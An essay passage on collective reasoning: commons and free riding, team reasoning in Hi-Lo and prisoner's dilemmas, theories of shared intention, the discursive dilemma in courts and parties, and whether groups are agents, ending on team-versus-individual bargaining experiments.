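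Baylor Johnson reaches a similar conclusion by listing the rules that Garrett Hardin's herdsmen follow. They want only to get as much as they can from the pasture and can communicate only by grazing more or fewer animals. Real people are seldom so limited. Someone who quietly cuts her own use of a commons, and does nothing else, acts as if she couldn't talk to the other users. Johnson concludes that she has no duty to make a sacrifice that will achieve nothing. Her duty is to work for a collective agreement and to keep it once it exists, even if she suspects that a few others are cheating. On this view, a conscientious person should ask "what arrangement should we have?" instead of "how much may I take?", even before any group exists to deliberate.

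The traditional objection comes from Thomas Hobbes, who wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". If the ten people promise to pay and nobody enforces the promise, each still gains 7 by breaking it. Vogel grants that some will, but replies that they now do something wrong because they break an agreement on which others depend. This explains well why free riding deserves blame, but Hobbes was asking whether words make people safe, and many people may still break the agreement to gain 7 units.

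For promises to work without enforcement, people must mind breaking them more than they want the 7 units they would gain. A follower of the Hardins could treat that reluctance as one more cost, like a fine people impose on themselves. Vogel would reject the comparison, since he thinks people who treat political agreements strategically make a moral category mistake. Baylor Johnson's position seems the most realistic. He expects any successful agreement to include monitoring and sanctions, but he expects these to fail unless most participants feel bound by the agreement even when they could cheat undetected.

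The size of the group matters too. David Hume, whom Cullity quotes, thought two neighbours could agree to drain a shared meadow because each knows the project will collapse if he fails to do his part. He thought a thousand people could not, because each would look for an excuse to leave the work to others. Vogel's prisoners are like the two neighbours. The driver who votes by secret ballot in a city of a million has exchanged no promises with anyone, so Vogel's argument applies to her only if a referendum counts as an agreement, though it applies much better to a committee.

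Someone also has to set up enforcement. Michael Taylor, in *Introduction to The Possibility of Cooperation*, treats Hobbes's theory as a theory of prisoner's dilemmas, while admitting that this is too simple. If setting up enforcement were itself a prisoner's dilemma, selfish people could never begin. Cullity argues that it is not, because nobody can free ride on whether a state exists, and everyone who benefits from a state wants one. Baylor Johnson gives a more practical reason for hope. When a herder removes a sheep, a neighbour can graze another on the grass she saved, but nobody can appropriate her organising work in that way. Johnson concedes that others can still leave that work to her.

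### Where the accounts predict different behaviour

Sagoff's explanation and the Hardins' both predict the driver's vote, so the vote doesn't favor either one. To find a case where the two predictions differ, researchers have to say in advance what counts as a want. If wants include wanting to do whatever is right, the Hardins' explanation fits any vote. The table below lists a self-interested voter separately from Lewinsohn-Zamir's voter, who cares about others but ranks the options the same way when shopping and when voting.

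| Case | Self-interested voter | Lewinsohn-Zamir's voter | Sagoff's citizen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A law costs her money and brings her nothing | Votes against it | Votes for it if others gain enough | Votes for it if she judges it right |
| A law would make everyone pay except her | Prefers it to a law without exemptions | Rejects it if others lose too much | Rejects it unless she can justify the exemption |
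| She can secure the good alone, at the same cost to her as under a law | Chooses alone as she would vote | Chooses alone as she would vote | May vote for the law and still not act alone |
| She learns, while shopping, that nearly everyone else has bought the device | Still does not buy | Buys | Need not buy, since she is acting as a consumer |
| She hears that a law is unfair, though its costs and benefits stay the same | Does not change her vote | Has no clear reason to change it | May change her vote |

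Among the original ten people, a law that exempted one of them would raise her payoff from 30 to 37 and cut everyone else's to 27. A selfish voter would want this exemption for herself, but one who values other people's money at half her own would turn it down, because she would gain 7 and count the others' combined loss of 27 as 13.5.

The third case is the cleanest test of Sagoff's view because it involves no cooperation problem. Suppose a woman owns the only bog in the county where a rare orchid grows, and a developer offers to buy it. Refusing would save the orchid and cost her as much money as a law against the sale would. Saving it doesn't depend on anyone else's compliance, so the Hardins cannot explain a difference between her choice and her vote. If she would sell the bog but also vote for the law, she is probably applying a different standard as a voter than as an owner. Sagoff's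 examples of speeding and disposable bottles do not test this, since both involve other drivers or shoppers.

Two examples bear on the first case. Sagoff's support for protecting a fish that is of no use to him counts against the selfish version, if he reports it accurately. So does the American League to Abolish Capital Punishment, which Cullity cites, because its hundreds of members can hardly have expected to face execution themselves. Neither example refutes Lewinsohn-Zamir, because the League's members may have cared about prisoners, and people who protect a fish may care about neighbours or descendants who would miss it.

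The selfish version also has trouble explaining why the driver votes at all. Voting takes time, and in a large electorate one vote almost never changes the result. Cullity calls mass turnout one of the most notorious failures of rational choice theory, which explains behaviour by individual interest, and thinks moral motives probably account for much of it. But the small chance of changing the result also weakens referendums as evidence for Sagoff. A voter gives up almost nothing by voting for what she thinks is right, so she may support a $300 device that she would reject if the decision were hers. Ten people voting with their own money would be a harder test, since each has a fair chance of casting the vote that makes them all pay.

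## Reasoning as "we": team reasoning and joint intention

Sagoff's citizen asks what "we" should do. In standard game theory, on which Russell Hardin relies, each player asks only what "I" should do, given what the others are likely to do. The economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach separately developed a theory that includes the "we" question, as the philosopher Natalie Gold recounts in *Team Reasoning*. Someone who reasons as a member of a team works out which combination of actions would be best for the group and then does her part. The theory gives Sagoff's "we" an exact meaning. It also suggests a position between his and the Hardins', since people might change the question they ask without changing what they want.

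### A game that individual reasoning cannot solve

Suppose Anna and Ben, who can't talk to each other, must each choose High or Low. They get 2 each if both choose High, 1 each if both choose Low, and nothing if their choices differ. Game theorists call this Hi-Lo. Neither player can gain by cheating the other, and most people think both should obviously choose High. Gold cites two such tasks, run by Bardsley and colleagues, in which 54 of 56 participants chose High.

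Standard game theory cannot explain why. It assumes that a rational player makes the best reply to what she expects the other to do, so Anna should choose High if she expects Ben to choose High, and Low if she expects him to choose Low. "Both High" and "both Low" are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that neither player could do better by changing only their own choice. To decide between them, Anna needs to know what Ben expects her to do, and Ben needs to know what Anna expects him to do.

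If Ben chooses High with probability p, High is worth 2p to Anna on average and Low is worth 1 − p, so High is better whenever p is more than one-third. She would therefore choose High if she thought Ben was equally likely to choose either. But Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, point out that she has no grounds for assuming this. She knows only that Ben is rational, and a rational player who expected the other to choose Low would choose Low every time. Gold and Sugden also find it unsatisfactory to explain success in so simple a game by supposing that people reason imperfectly and are drawn to the bigger number.

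If Anna asks "what should we do?", she compares the four combinations of choices and sees that both players choosing High is the best. Her part is to choose High.

### The steps of team reasoning

Gold and Sugden set out the reasoning from the viewpoint of one member, roughly as follows:

1. I am a member of this group.
2. Every member identifies with the group, which means thinking of it as a single agent with a single objective.
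3. Every member wants the group's payoff to be as high as possible.
4. One combination of actions gives the group a higher payoff than any other.
5. Therefore, I should do my part in that combination.

The second, third and fourth steps have to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on. The group's payoff function scores each outcome by how well it serves the group's objective. In Hi-Lo, the score can be the payoff that Anna and Ben share, which is 2, 1 or 0.

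If the group has only one member, the same steps describe ordinary individual reasoning. In a larger group, the agent changes, and so do the question and the options, since Anna now compares combinations of actions rather than her own two choices. Her wants can stay the same. A team reasoner need not be a citizen in Sagoff's sense, since two burglars who need to meet at the better of two hiding places can reason as a team without judging what is right for the community. But a team can have a moral objective. The philosopher Donald Regan proposed in 1980 that each of us should cooperate with whoever else is willing, to bring about the best consequences overall.

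Asking "what should we do?" is also different from asking "what if everyone did that?" Istrate (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, studies players who choose the action that would be best if everybody chose it. In one of his games, twenty people can each submit their name for a prize, but a person wins only if nobody else submits. Nobody wins if all twenty submit or if none do. A team would want exactly one member to submit, although without talking they would struggle to settle which one.

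### Why caring about the group is not enough

In a prisoner's dilemma used by Gold and Sugden, Anna and Ben get 8 each if both cooperate and 6 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets nothing. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Now suppose they reason as a team and take the average of their payoffs as the group's payoff. The average is 8 if both cooperate, 6 if both defect and 5 if only one does, so both should cooperate. (By the same reasoning, the ten people with the common pot would all pay without a vote.)

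This might seem to be a roundabout way of saying that Anna cares about Ben. To see the difference, suppose that she does want the average to be as high as possible, but still asks what "I" should do. Her choices now look like this:

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| Anna cooperates | 8 | 5 |
| Anna defects | 5 | 6 |

This is another version of Hi-Lo. If Anna expects Ben to defect, she helps the pair most by defecting too. Bacharach called such a player a team benefactor, to distinguish her from a team reasoner, as Petersson (2017) explains in *Team Reasoning and Collective Intentionality*. Lewinsohn-Zamir's hopeless shopper, who cares about others but expects her effort to achieve nothing, is in much the same position. A binding law would solve her problem, and so would team reasoning if she could rely on the others to reason that way too.

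The game theorist Ken Binmore thinks that anyone who finds cooperation rational in a prisoner's dilemma has produced "a wrong analysis of the wrong game". If the payoffs record everything that matters to the players, someone who prefers to defect whatever the other does will defect. Gold and Sugden agree that she will defect if she thinks of herself as an individual. But they reply that the payoffs record what she wants to achieve as an individual, and that she may want something else as a member of a pair. Petersson holds, more cautiously, that people who think as a team have changed the game rather than solved it.

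Gold and Sugden cite a review in which typically 40 to 50 per cent of participants cooperated in these games when they played once, anonymously and for money. Kindness could produce the same choices, so these rates are weak evidence of team reasoning.

### When people think as a team

Bacharach thought that people see a situation as "we" or as "I" without choosing to, much as they see the duck-rabbit drawing as either a duck or a rabbit. Some features of a game make the "we" view more likely, particularly the chance to escape an outcome that is worse for everyone. The chance to double-cross a partner makes it less likely. Hi-Lo offers only the first chance, while a prisoner's dilemma offers both, which would explain why people disagree about what to do in it.

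Someone who sees the game as a problem for "us" may doubt that her partner does. Suppose Anna and Ben each have a chance w of thinking as a team, and otherwise defect. If they cooperate whenever they think as a team, the group's expected payoff is 8w² + 10w(1 − w) + 6(1 − w)², or 6 − 2w + 4w². Always defecting would give them 6, so this is better only if w is above one-half. Even a committed team reasoner should therefore defect in this game if she thinks her partner is unlikely to be one. In games where one cooperator is better for the group than none, she should cooperate however unlikely her partner is to be a team reasoner.

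For Sugden, a person can choose to endorse team reasoning, and she needs some assurance that the others have endorsed it too. That assurance might come from their public commitments or from having seen people like them cooperate before. Gold explains that Sugden's team reasoner stands ready to do her part, but would not pursue the group's objective when the others don't. Bacharach's team reasoner adopts the objective fully enough to do so, and can end up worse off than if she had thought only of herself.

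Roth (2014), in *Team reasoning and shared intention*, questions what entitles anyone to believe that the others are team reasoners. If Anna must first gather evidence about how Ben will think, she seems to be predicting what he will do and choosing her best response, as an individual reasoner would. Roth argues that for team reasoning to differ fundamentally from individual reasoning, her belief must be rational without resting on evidence in the usual way. This requirement is demanding in a game between strangers. It is less troubling in a committee whose members have just told one another what they will do, although the theory then depends on their having reason to believe each other.

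In Sugden's version, meetings have an obvious purpose. Gold and Sugden picture a group reasoning at an open meeting, where someone announces each premise and everyone acknowledges it. In Bacharach's version, they have a different purpose, because face-to-face contact may lead people to see a problem as "ours" even if nobody promises anything. But neither version requires a meeting, and the participants who chose High did so without one.

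### What a team should want

The steps of team reasoning don't specify the group's payoff function. Bacharach's minimum condition is that if one outcome is better than another for some members and worse for none, the group should prefer it. This condition is weak, and in the prisoner's dilemma above it excludes only mutual defection. A function that counts Anna's payoff five times as heavily as Ben's gives 48 when both cooperate and 50 when Ben cooperates and Anna defects, so under team reasoning Ben should let Anna exploit him. A theorist who chose the weights after seeing the outcome could justify any of the other three outcomes.

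One reply is to fix the function in advance, and many theorists use the average. But Karpus and Gold (2016), in a review also called *Team Reasoning*, show that maximizing the average can require one player to give up everything. In their example, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 1, but if the first player defects while the second cooperates, the first gets 5 and the second gets nothing. That last outcome has the highest average. This may suit a theory meant to explain extreme self-sacrifice, but it is an odd explanation of why ordinary people cooperate. Averaging also assumes that one person's payoff can be compared with another's.

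Sugden instead requires that each member get more than she could guarantee herself whatever the others did, and that each member's participation be necessary for these gains. In the example with the sacrifice, only mutual cooperation qualifies. In Hi-Lo, however, "both Low" qualifies as well as "both High", since it gives each player 1 and neither can guarantee more than 0 alone. Karpus and Radzvilas therefore propose choosing the outcome with the most mutual benefit, which they measure by the smallest gain any member receives. If one player gains 3 and the other 2, the mutual benefit is 2. Their rule selects High in Hi-Lo and cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

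These replies answer the charge that anything goes, but they do so by adding a view about fairness. Members of a real group may disagree about that view, and they can't work out how much each person's interests count by asking "what should we do?"

### What it means for "us" to intend something

A team reasoner comes to intend to do her part in something the group does. Philosophers disagree about how this differs from an ordinary intention. They use "content" for what a person intends, which is narrower than the content of a whole line of reasoning. So they can say that two intentions have the same content even though the reasoning behind each had a different agent.

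Michael Bratman puts the difference in the content of the intentions. On his view, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, two people share an intention to wash the dishes if each intends that *they* wash the dishes, partly because the other intends it too, and in a way that fits both their plans. All this must be common knowledge between them. Their plans can differ, as when one cares only about the detergent and the other only about the water temperature, but if they insist on different detergents, they have no shared intention. His account needs no group mind or special attitude, because "we" appears only in what each individual intends.

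Petersson argues that this is not enough for team reasoning. Bratman's dishwasher can ask the team benefactor's question, "what should I do for us?", but in Hi-Lo she can't work out which option to choose by asking it. This doesn't refute Bratman, who never claimed to solve Hi-Lo.

Searle thinks the difference lies in the attitude. For him, "we intend" is a basic kind of intention, which exists in individual minds but cannot be built from "I intend". In his example, actors who run for shelter as part of a performance have this intention, while people who run from real rain do not. Searle allows that someone could have such an intention even if she were hallucinating her companions. Critics reply that if none of the actors knew about the others' intentions, it would be an accident that they performed together.

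Raimo Tuomela also says the attitude matters. He calls it the "we-mode" and ties it more closely to beliefs about other people. *Collective intentionality, complex economic behavior, and valuation* (Davis, 2004) presents Tuomela's analysis of shared fear, in which a member "we-fears" something if she fears it, believes the group fears it, and believes that the members mutually believe this. Petersson finds that Tuomela's definitions, which mostly list what members intend and believe, don't match his aim. Two people could meet those conditions in Hi-Lo and both choose Low.

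Petersson suggests that "we" can belong to the point of view from which someone intends. A woman who has just phoned home may say "it's raining" and mean that it is raining at home, without mentioning the place. Similarly, someone can intend from the group's point of view without the group being part of what she intends.

For Gilbert, the difference lies in the subject. People who commit themselves jointly form what she calls a plural subject, and each then owes it to the others to do her part. If a football player abandons an agreed play, his teammates are entitled to rebuke him. They would have no such right if each had merely formed a private intention. In *Shared intention and personal intentions* (2009), Gilbert uses this point about obligation to argue against accounts built from matching personal intentions. Davis reports that Sugden rejects obligation as part of the theory because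 he wants to explain team members' actions by their preferences. Gilbert's view fits a committee that has agreed on a plan better than it fits two strangers who both choose High.

In a companion paper, *Collective Intentions and Team Agency*, Gold and Sugden (2006) look for what makes an intention collective in the reasoning that produces it. They argue that the core analyses in terms of mental states are too broad, because they count behaviour in every Nash equilibrium as collective. This would include two prisoners who both confess, each expecting the other to, which is clearly wrong. If a collective intention is one that results from team reasoning, the prisoners don't have one. Some philosophers object that people often act together spontaneously, without reasoning first. Gold answers that the theory describes the logic behind a choice, and people may follow that logic without being aware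 of it.

### Experiments on team reasoning

Kindness or trust can also produce cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, so researchers testing team reasoning have mostly used games where the players want to coordinate, and have made coordination harder than in Hi-Lo. The usual rival explanation is cognitive hierarchy theory, which holds that people reason as individuals but assume others think less deeply than they do. The most basic player picks at random, the next makes the best reply to a random picker, and so on.

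Bardsley and colleagues, whose experiments Karpus and Gold review, asked pairs of players to choose among four options with no distinguishing labels. In one game, matching on any of three options paid 10 each, and matching on the fourth paid 9 each. An individual reasoner who expects the other player to pick at random should choose a 10, which is worth 2.5 on average, compared with 2.25 for the 9. A team reasoner should choose the 9, because both players can identify it as the only one, whereas two players who each pick a 10 will match only a third of the time, for an average of 3⅓. Results in Amsterdam favoured team reasoning, and results in Nottingham favoured the individual account. The researchers suspected that other tasks in the same sessions had influenced the players. In Amsterdam these tasks involved picking the odd one out, which may have drawn attention to the 9.

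Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2013) ran eleven games in which two players had to choose the same slice of a pie. Team reasoning, as they understood it, always favoured the third slice, because the players could not tell the other two apart in any way that helped them coordinate. Four of the games show how much the results varied:

| Payoffs for matching on slice 1 | Slice 2 | Slice 3 | Players choosing slice 3 |
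|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 11 | 11 and 9 | 10 and 10 | 86% |
| 9 and 10 | 10 and 9 | 9 and 9 | 74% |
| 10 and 10 | 10 and 10 | 9 and 9 | 18% |
| 9 and 10 | 10 and 9 | 9 and 8 | 4% |

The third slice was the most common choice in seven of the eleven games. Cognitive hierarchy theory could also explain three of those seven, and the four games where team reasoning failed. The 18% is especially hard to explain by team reasoning, since players who picked between the two 10s could expect to match only half the time.

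Karpus and Gold point out that the measure of mutual benefit proposed by Karpus and Radzvilas would fit three of the four failures. On that measure, a team would discard the 9s because both players prefer either of the 10s, and would then have to guess between the 10s. The suggestion is reasonable, but it needs to be tested on new games because it changes the group's objective after the results are known, which is what critics of a flexible payoff function worry about.

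Colman and colleagues (2008) used five games more like the prisoner's dilemma. In one, the best outcome for the pair paid 8 each, while the only Nash equilibrium paid 6 each. Slightly more than half the participants chose the team's option in four of the games, and 86% chose it in the other. Someone who cared about her partner's earnings and expected cooperation might have made the same choice, so these results are weaker evidence of team reasoning than the high figures from the pie games.

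*Testing team reasoning* (2022) reports more direct evidence that people's choices are linked to whether they think of themselves as a group, at least in coordination games where the players' interests coincide. This link does not show what makes people identify with a group. According to Karpus and Gold, none of the experiments they reviewed set out to test that, or to distinguish Bacharach's account, in which the shift to a group perspective is involuntary, from Sugden's, in which it is a choice based on assurance.

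## How a group's conclusions can differ from its members' conclusions

Anna and Ben both already knew which outcome was best for the pair, so they only had to work out how to act together. Members of a court or committee often disagree about the facts and the rules, and have to combine their separate answers into one decision. The method they use to combine them can produce a verdict that most members reject, even if every member reasons without error.

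### Three judges and a contract

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager identified the problem in courts with several judges. The philosopher Philip Pettit retells one of their cases in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003). Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Under the law, he is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and his conduct breached it. The judges vote as follows.

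| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | No |
| Judge B | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Judge A thinks there was a valid contract but the defendant kept to it. Judge B thinks he did what such a contract would forbid, but that no valid contract existed. Judge C thinks there was a valid contract and he broke it. If the court votes on liability, the defendant wins by two votes to one. If it votes on the contract and the breach separately and then applies the law, he loses, because A and C form a majority that there was a contract, and B and C form a majority that he did what it would forbid.

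Pettit calls the general problem the discursive dilemma. It can arise whenever people agree that their answers to some questions settle another. For example, a panel might have to restrict an AI model if it is both dangerous and poorly safeguarded. In one of Pettit's examples, three workers who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to fund protection against electrocution. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the protection would be effective and the loss of pay is bearable.

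| | Serious danger? | Effective protection? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Worker B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worker C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

All three workers oppose the sacrifice, each for a different reason. But each premise has a majority in favor, so a chairperson who took a vote on the premises and drew the conclusion would commit the workers to a sacrifice that none of them supports.

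### Why a better voting rule does not help

Majority voting might simply be a bad rule. But in 2002 Pettit and the philosopher Christian List proved that no other rule can meet four conditions that seem reasonable. Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, lists the conditions, which in plain words are:

- **Universal domain:** the rule works whatever the members think, as long as each has a consistent view on every question.
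- **Collective rationality:** the group reaches an answer to every question, and its answers are consistent.
- **Anonymity:** every member's views count equally, so it makes no difference which member holds which views.
- **Systematicity:** the group's answer to a question depends only on the members' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.

The contract case shows why no rule can meet all four conditions when the questions are connected. Two of the three judges say there was a contract, two say there was a breach, and two say the defendant is not liable. Anonymity means that only the number of judges matters, and systematicity means that the same number must have the same effect on every question. If two judges are enough for the court to accept a claim, it accepts that there was a contract, that there was a breach and that the defendant is not liable, which is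 inconsistent. If two are not enough, the court must side with the lone judge each time, since it has to answer every question, and it finds no contract, no breach and a liable defendant, which is also inconsistent.

A larger court can have the same trouble. Suppose that four of nine judges find both a contract and a breach, three find neither, one finds only a contract and one finds only a breach. Five judges then support each premise, but five reject liability. With an even number of judges, a tie on one question is enough to cause trouble, because "contract" and "no contract" have equal support and the rule must accept both or neither.

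A group that wants a decision therefore has to relax one of the conditions. It could require a larger majority, but it might then often reach no answer. With three connected questions, requiring more than two-thirds guarantees consistency, but a court of three would then need unanimity, and the judges in the contract case don't all agree on any of the questions. The court could give one judge's views more weight, but it would lose some of what the others know. The problem would also disappear if the judges could be lined up in a single order so that the yes votes on each question all came from one end. The majority would then always agree with the judge in the middle, whose own views are consistent. List and Pettit doubt that discussion reliably produces such an alignment, even on a panel of experts.

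They prefer to relax systematicity and give some questions priority. A court that votes on the premises does this by ignoring the judges' votes on liability. A court that votes on the conclusion does it too, but has to give up its finding of a contract or of a breach, and the votes provide no reason to choose one over the other. Another procedure picks the consistent set of answers that overrules the fewest individual votes. In the contract case, this produces a three-way tie, because adopting any one judge's answers overrules four votes.

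The theorem shows that a group's set of judgements can differ from the sets its members hold, but not that the group considers a different kind of question. Each judge considered the contract, the breach and liability under the same law as the court, and a judge sitting alone would have had to answer the same questions.

### When a group has to consult its own record

Pettit's further argument does bear on the content of reasoning. He considers groups with a common purpose, such as trade unions, companies and research teams. Their members have to discuss their opportunities and which means would work, so the group builds up a record of judgements. Eventually, some of those judgements will settle how it ought to answer a new question. If the members ignore the record when they vote, the group may contradict itself. If it does, its actions can't all serve the same purpose, and neither members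 nor outsiders will take it seriously for long. Pettit concludes that the group must try to be consistent as a body, which he calls "collectivizing reason".

His example is a political party. In March a majority of its members vote not to raise taxes, and in June a majority vote to spend more on defence. In September they must decide whether to spend more in other areas.

| | Raise taxes? | Spend more on defence? | Spend more elsewhere? |
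|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | No | Yes | No, spend less |
| Member B | No | No, spend less | Yes |
| Member C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | No | Yes | Yes |

Member A would cut other spending to pay for more defence, Member B would cut defence to pay for more of the other spending, and Member C would raise taxes to pay for more of both. Each position is consistent, but a majority opposes raising taxes while majorities also support increasing each kind of spending, and the party can't pay for those increases unless it borrows.

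To avoid this, the members have to ask what the party can promise in September, given what it promised in March and June. Member C would not need to ask this if she were thinking only for herself, because the higher taxes she favours would cover the spending. As a member of the party, she has to consider what "we" have already committed ourselves to, and reason from the premise that taxes will stay where they are, although she voted against it.

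The party could instead break its March promise. Pettit expects groups to do this occasionally, but a party that always revised its past commitments to suit its latest vote would lose credibility, just as it would if it contradicted itself. He therefore thinks groups will often have to let their earlier judgements decide later ones.

Discussion can help a group deal with such conflicts. Moen reports that Pettit favours a procedure in which members vote, learn how the others voted, and then discuss how to remove any inconsistency before they vote again. In that discussion, the three judges would have to consider that their court finds a contract, a breach and no liability. None of them has this inconsistency in her own views, so none would have had reason to think about it alone.

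This is better evidence of a change in content than the voting tables alone, but the change doesn't always depend on deliberating with others. A judge who sits alone and follows precedent also reasons from premises she may reject, because her role requires her to respect a record that other people helped to make.

### What makes a group an agent

For Pettit, a group that reasons in this way is an agent in its own right if it meets two conditions. It must have a shared purpose and form judgements and intentions to pursue it. It must also keep those judgements and intentions consistent over time, revise them when the evidence changes, and act on them. Mutual awareness among the members, which Bratman and others use to explain joint intention, does not guarantee this consistency. Even if every member knows that the majority vote determines the group's view, the group can still contradict itself.

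Pettit also calls such groups persons, because they make statements in their own name and others can hold them to what they said. Polls may show that the public wants lower taxes and more spending of every kind, but each respondent may be consistent, so nobody is to blame for the inconsistency. If a party adopted the same programme, voters could fairly criticise it. By this standard, the drivers who vote in a referendum on antipollution devices are not a group agent, though their city council may be one. In *How to tell if a group is an agent* (2014), Pettit stresses that group agents, like people, can make contracts and commitments.

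He describes these groups as persons "of a bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic variety". They have no perception or memory of their own, and their judgements cover only matters related to their purpose. But he thinks a group can intend something before any of its members does. Once the workers have voted on the premises, the chairperson can announce that the group intends to give up the pay rise. The workers form their own intentions to play their parts only afterwards.

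### Wolves and habitats

Shockley (2009), in *Environmental Policy With Integrity*, applies the dilemma to three experts who must decide whether Idaho should allow a limited wolf hunt. They vote on whether the state has more wolves than the population needs to sustain itself, and on whether a hunt should be allowed if so. If their votes follow the same pattern as the judges' votes, a majority accepts each premise but a majority opposes the hunt.

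Shockley thinks policymakers should generally base their decisions on the premises. A policy has to last for years, and those who apply it to new cases need to know the reasons for it. Public reasons also let people hold the whole body accountable and see what would justify a change. For example, if the experts approved the hunt partly because wolves were numerous, a sharp fall in the wolf population would be a reason to stop it. Shockley calls this faithfulness to the principles behind past decisions "integrity", a term borrowed from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin.

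He also considers a case that is harder for his view. Three people want to preserve a habitat, one for the sake of its animals, another for future generations, and the third because she believes humans have a duty of stewardship. Any one of these reasons would justify preserving it, but each has only one supporter. If the group voted on the premises, it would reject all three reasons and therefore the policy, even though every member favours it.

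Shockley accepts that voting on the conclusion makes sense when a decision is a one-off, or when the aim is only to answer a simple factual question correctly. But he argues that a bare vote to preserve this habitat would offer no guidance about the next one. He is right, but that is a poor reason to leave this habitat unprotected, because the three could preserve it now and keep looking for a principle they share.

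Shockley cites Sagoff's account of the Quincy Library Group, in which former adversaries in a Californian town drew up a forest plan together, as evidence from practice. National interest groups later undermined the group's efforts, and Shockley argues that policy became unstable because no single body was still accountable for it. The case supports making one body responsible for a plan, but it doesn't test whether that body should vote on premises or conclusions.

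### Members who vote tactically

In all these examples, the members vote honestly. Moen argues that we can't expect this of real groups, and that the case for group agents fails without it. For example, a committee might agree to give a junior academic tenure if she is good at both research and teaching. Member A thinks she is good at both, Member B approves only of her research, and Member C only of her teaching. If they vote honestly on the premises, she gets tenure although B and C oppose it. B can prevent this by voting against her on research, which makes that vote two to one against her.

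If B and C cared more about the committee's judgements of her research and teaching than about the result, they would have no reason to misreport their own judgements. But if the committee voted on the conclusion, they would have a reason to vote for tenure, so that the committee did not overrule their favourable judgements. Moen finds that whichever procedure the committee uses, members who care most about the result will refuse tenure, and those who care most about the reasons will grant it. He concludes that the members' preferences control the outcome, and that the group has no mind of its own.

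In another of Moen's examples, all three members of a political party believe that greenhouse gas emissions cause global warming. Two of them oppose cutting emissions, one because she fears for the economy and the other because he fears for individual liberty. The party will decide by voting on the premises, so to make sure the cuts are blocked, both vote that emissions do not cause warming. The party then officially holds a view that every member believes is false. He argues that we can't explain this as an agent's honest mistake about the evidence, and have to look at what the members were trying to achieve.

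List and Pettit suggest two remedies for tactical voting. A group can choose a procedure that suits what its members care about, or it can encourage a culture in which colleagues approve of honest voting. Moen replies that under the first remedy the members' preferences still determine the result. He argues that the second works only if members know one another's real opinions and disapprove of tactical voting, which is unlikely when most of them like the outcome.

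But Moen grants that a group whose members preferred honesty would control its own judgements in the way Pettit describes. The strength of his objection therefore depends on how people vote. Tactical voting can even widen the gap between a group's judgements and its members' beliefs, as it does in the party. Such voting is a more serious problem for anyone who reads a group's minutes to learn what it reasoned about. The tenure committee's minutes would record a low opinion of the candidate's research, even though B was thinking about her teaching.

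### Does a consistent record need a group agent?

The philosopher Anthony Quinton, whom Pettit quotes, held that when we attribute a belief to a group, we are indirectly attributing it to all or most of its members. The workers' case is a counterexample if the group has agreed to decide by voting on the premises, because the group then judges the sacrifice worthwhile although no worker does. A more careful sceptic would say that the workers' votes on the premises, together with the procedure they accepted, fully explain the result. A spreadsheet could apply the same procedure and produce an equally consistent record without being an agent. Sugden's theory of team reasoning also gives the sceptic some support, since all the reasoning it describes takes place in individual minds.

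Pettit agrees that there is nothing mysterious about a group's judgements. Exactly duplicating the members' judgements and their willingness to follow a procedure, he says, would duplicate the group's judgements too. He argues that such groups are agents because they form judgements, act on them and answer for them much as other agents do, and he sees no good reason to treat this as mere appearance. Describing them as agents is also often the most practical approach. A customer who wants to know whether a company will honour a contract, for example, would do better to look at the company's commitments than to ask what each director privately thinks.

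The sceptic can accept that this way of talking is useful and still deny that the group is an agent in addition to its members. Whether it is one matters for deciding whom to hold responsible, but much less for deciding what groups reason about, because the party's members have to reconcile September's decision with March's either way.

### What group unity costs the members

The philosopher Carol Rovane accepts that groups can be agents, but she rejects Pettit's view that their members remain whole agents in their own right. She argues that rational unity takes effort and that no one has it by nature. People can achieve it within a group, a whole human life or part of one. When a group achieves it, its members typically can't achieve it across their whole lives, because some of their thinking belongs to the group's point of view.

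Suppose one of the workers is also the company's treasurer. She thinks giving up the pay rise is a mistake, but she has to plan the company's budget as though the sacrifice were worthwhile. On Rovane's account, her reasoning as treasurer belongs to the company's point of view. That reasoning and her other views may each be internally consistent, but they are inconsistent with each other.

Pettit gives the human being priority over the company. The treasurer decides whether to act for the company or for herself, she can usually leave, and her colleagues praise or blame her by name for what she does. He also doubts that two persons could compete within one mind. When two people have run out of arguments and still disagree, they can toss a coin, but he can't see how the treasurer and her company could do this within her mind.

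Her position may be less divided than Rovane's account suggests. She can base the budget on the company's decision without believing the decision was right, much as a barrister presents a client's story without vouching for it. She then has one consistent set of beliefs, which includes a belief about what the company decided. Rovane's description is more convincing for someone who has relied on her employer's assumptions for so long that she no longer notices they are not her own.

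## Experiments comparing groups with individuals

Pettit's worked examples of courts, companies and parties show that a group's conclusions can differ from its members', but not how often this happens in practice. Experimenters try to find out by giving the same task to people who decide alone and to people who decide together. Most record only the choices, so it takes further argument to work out whether a group had a different question, option, standard, agent or premise in mind.

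### Teams that bargain harder

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If she refuses, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but many people turn down offers they find insulting. In 1998 Bornstein and Yaniv compared individuals with teams of three. The teams demanded more when they made an offer and accepted less when they received one, as Cooper and Kagel recount in *Are Two Heads Better than One?* (2004).

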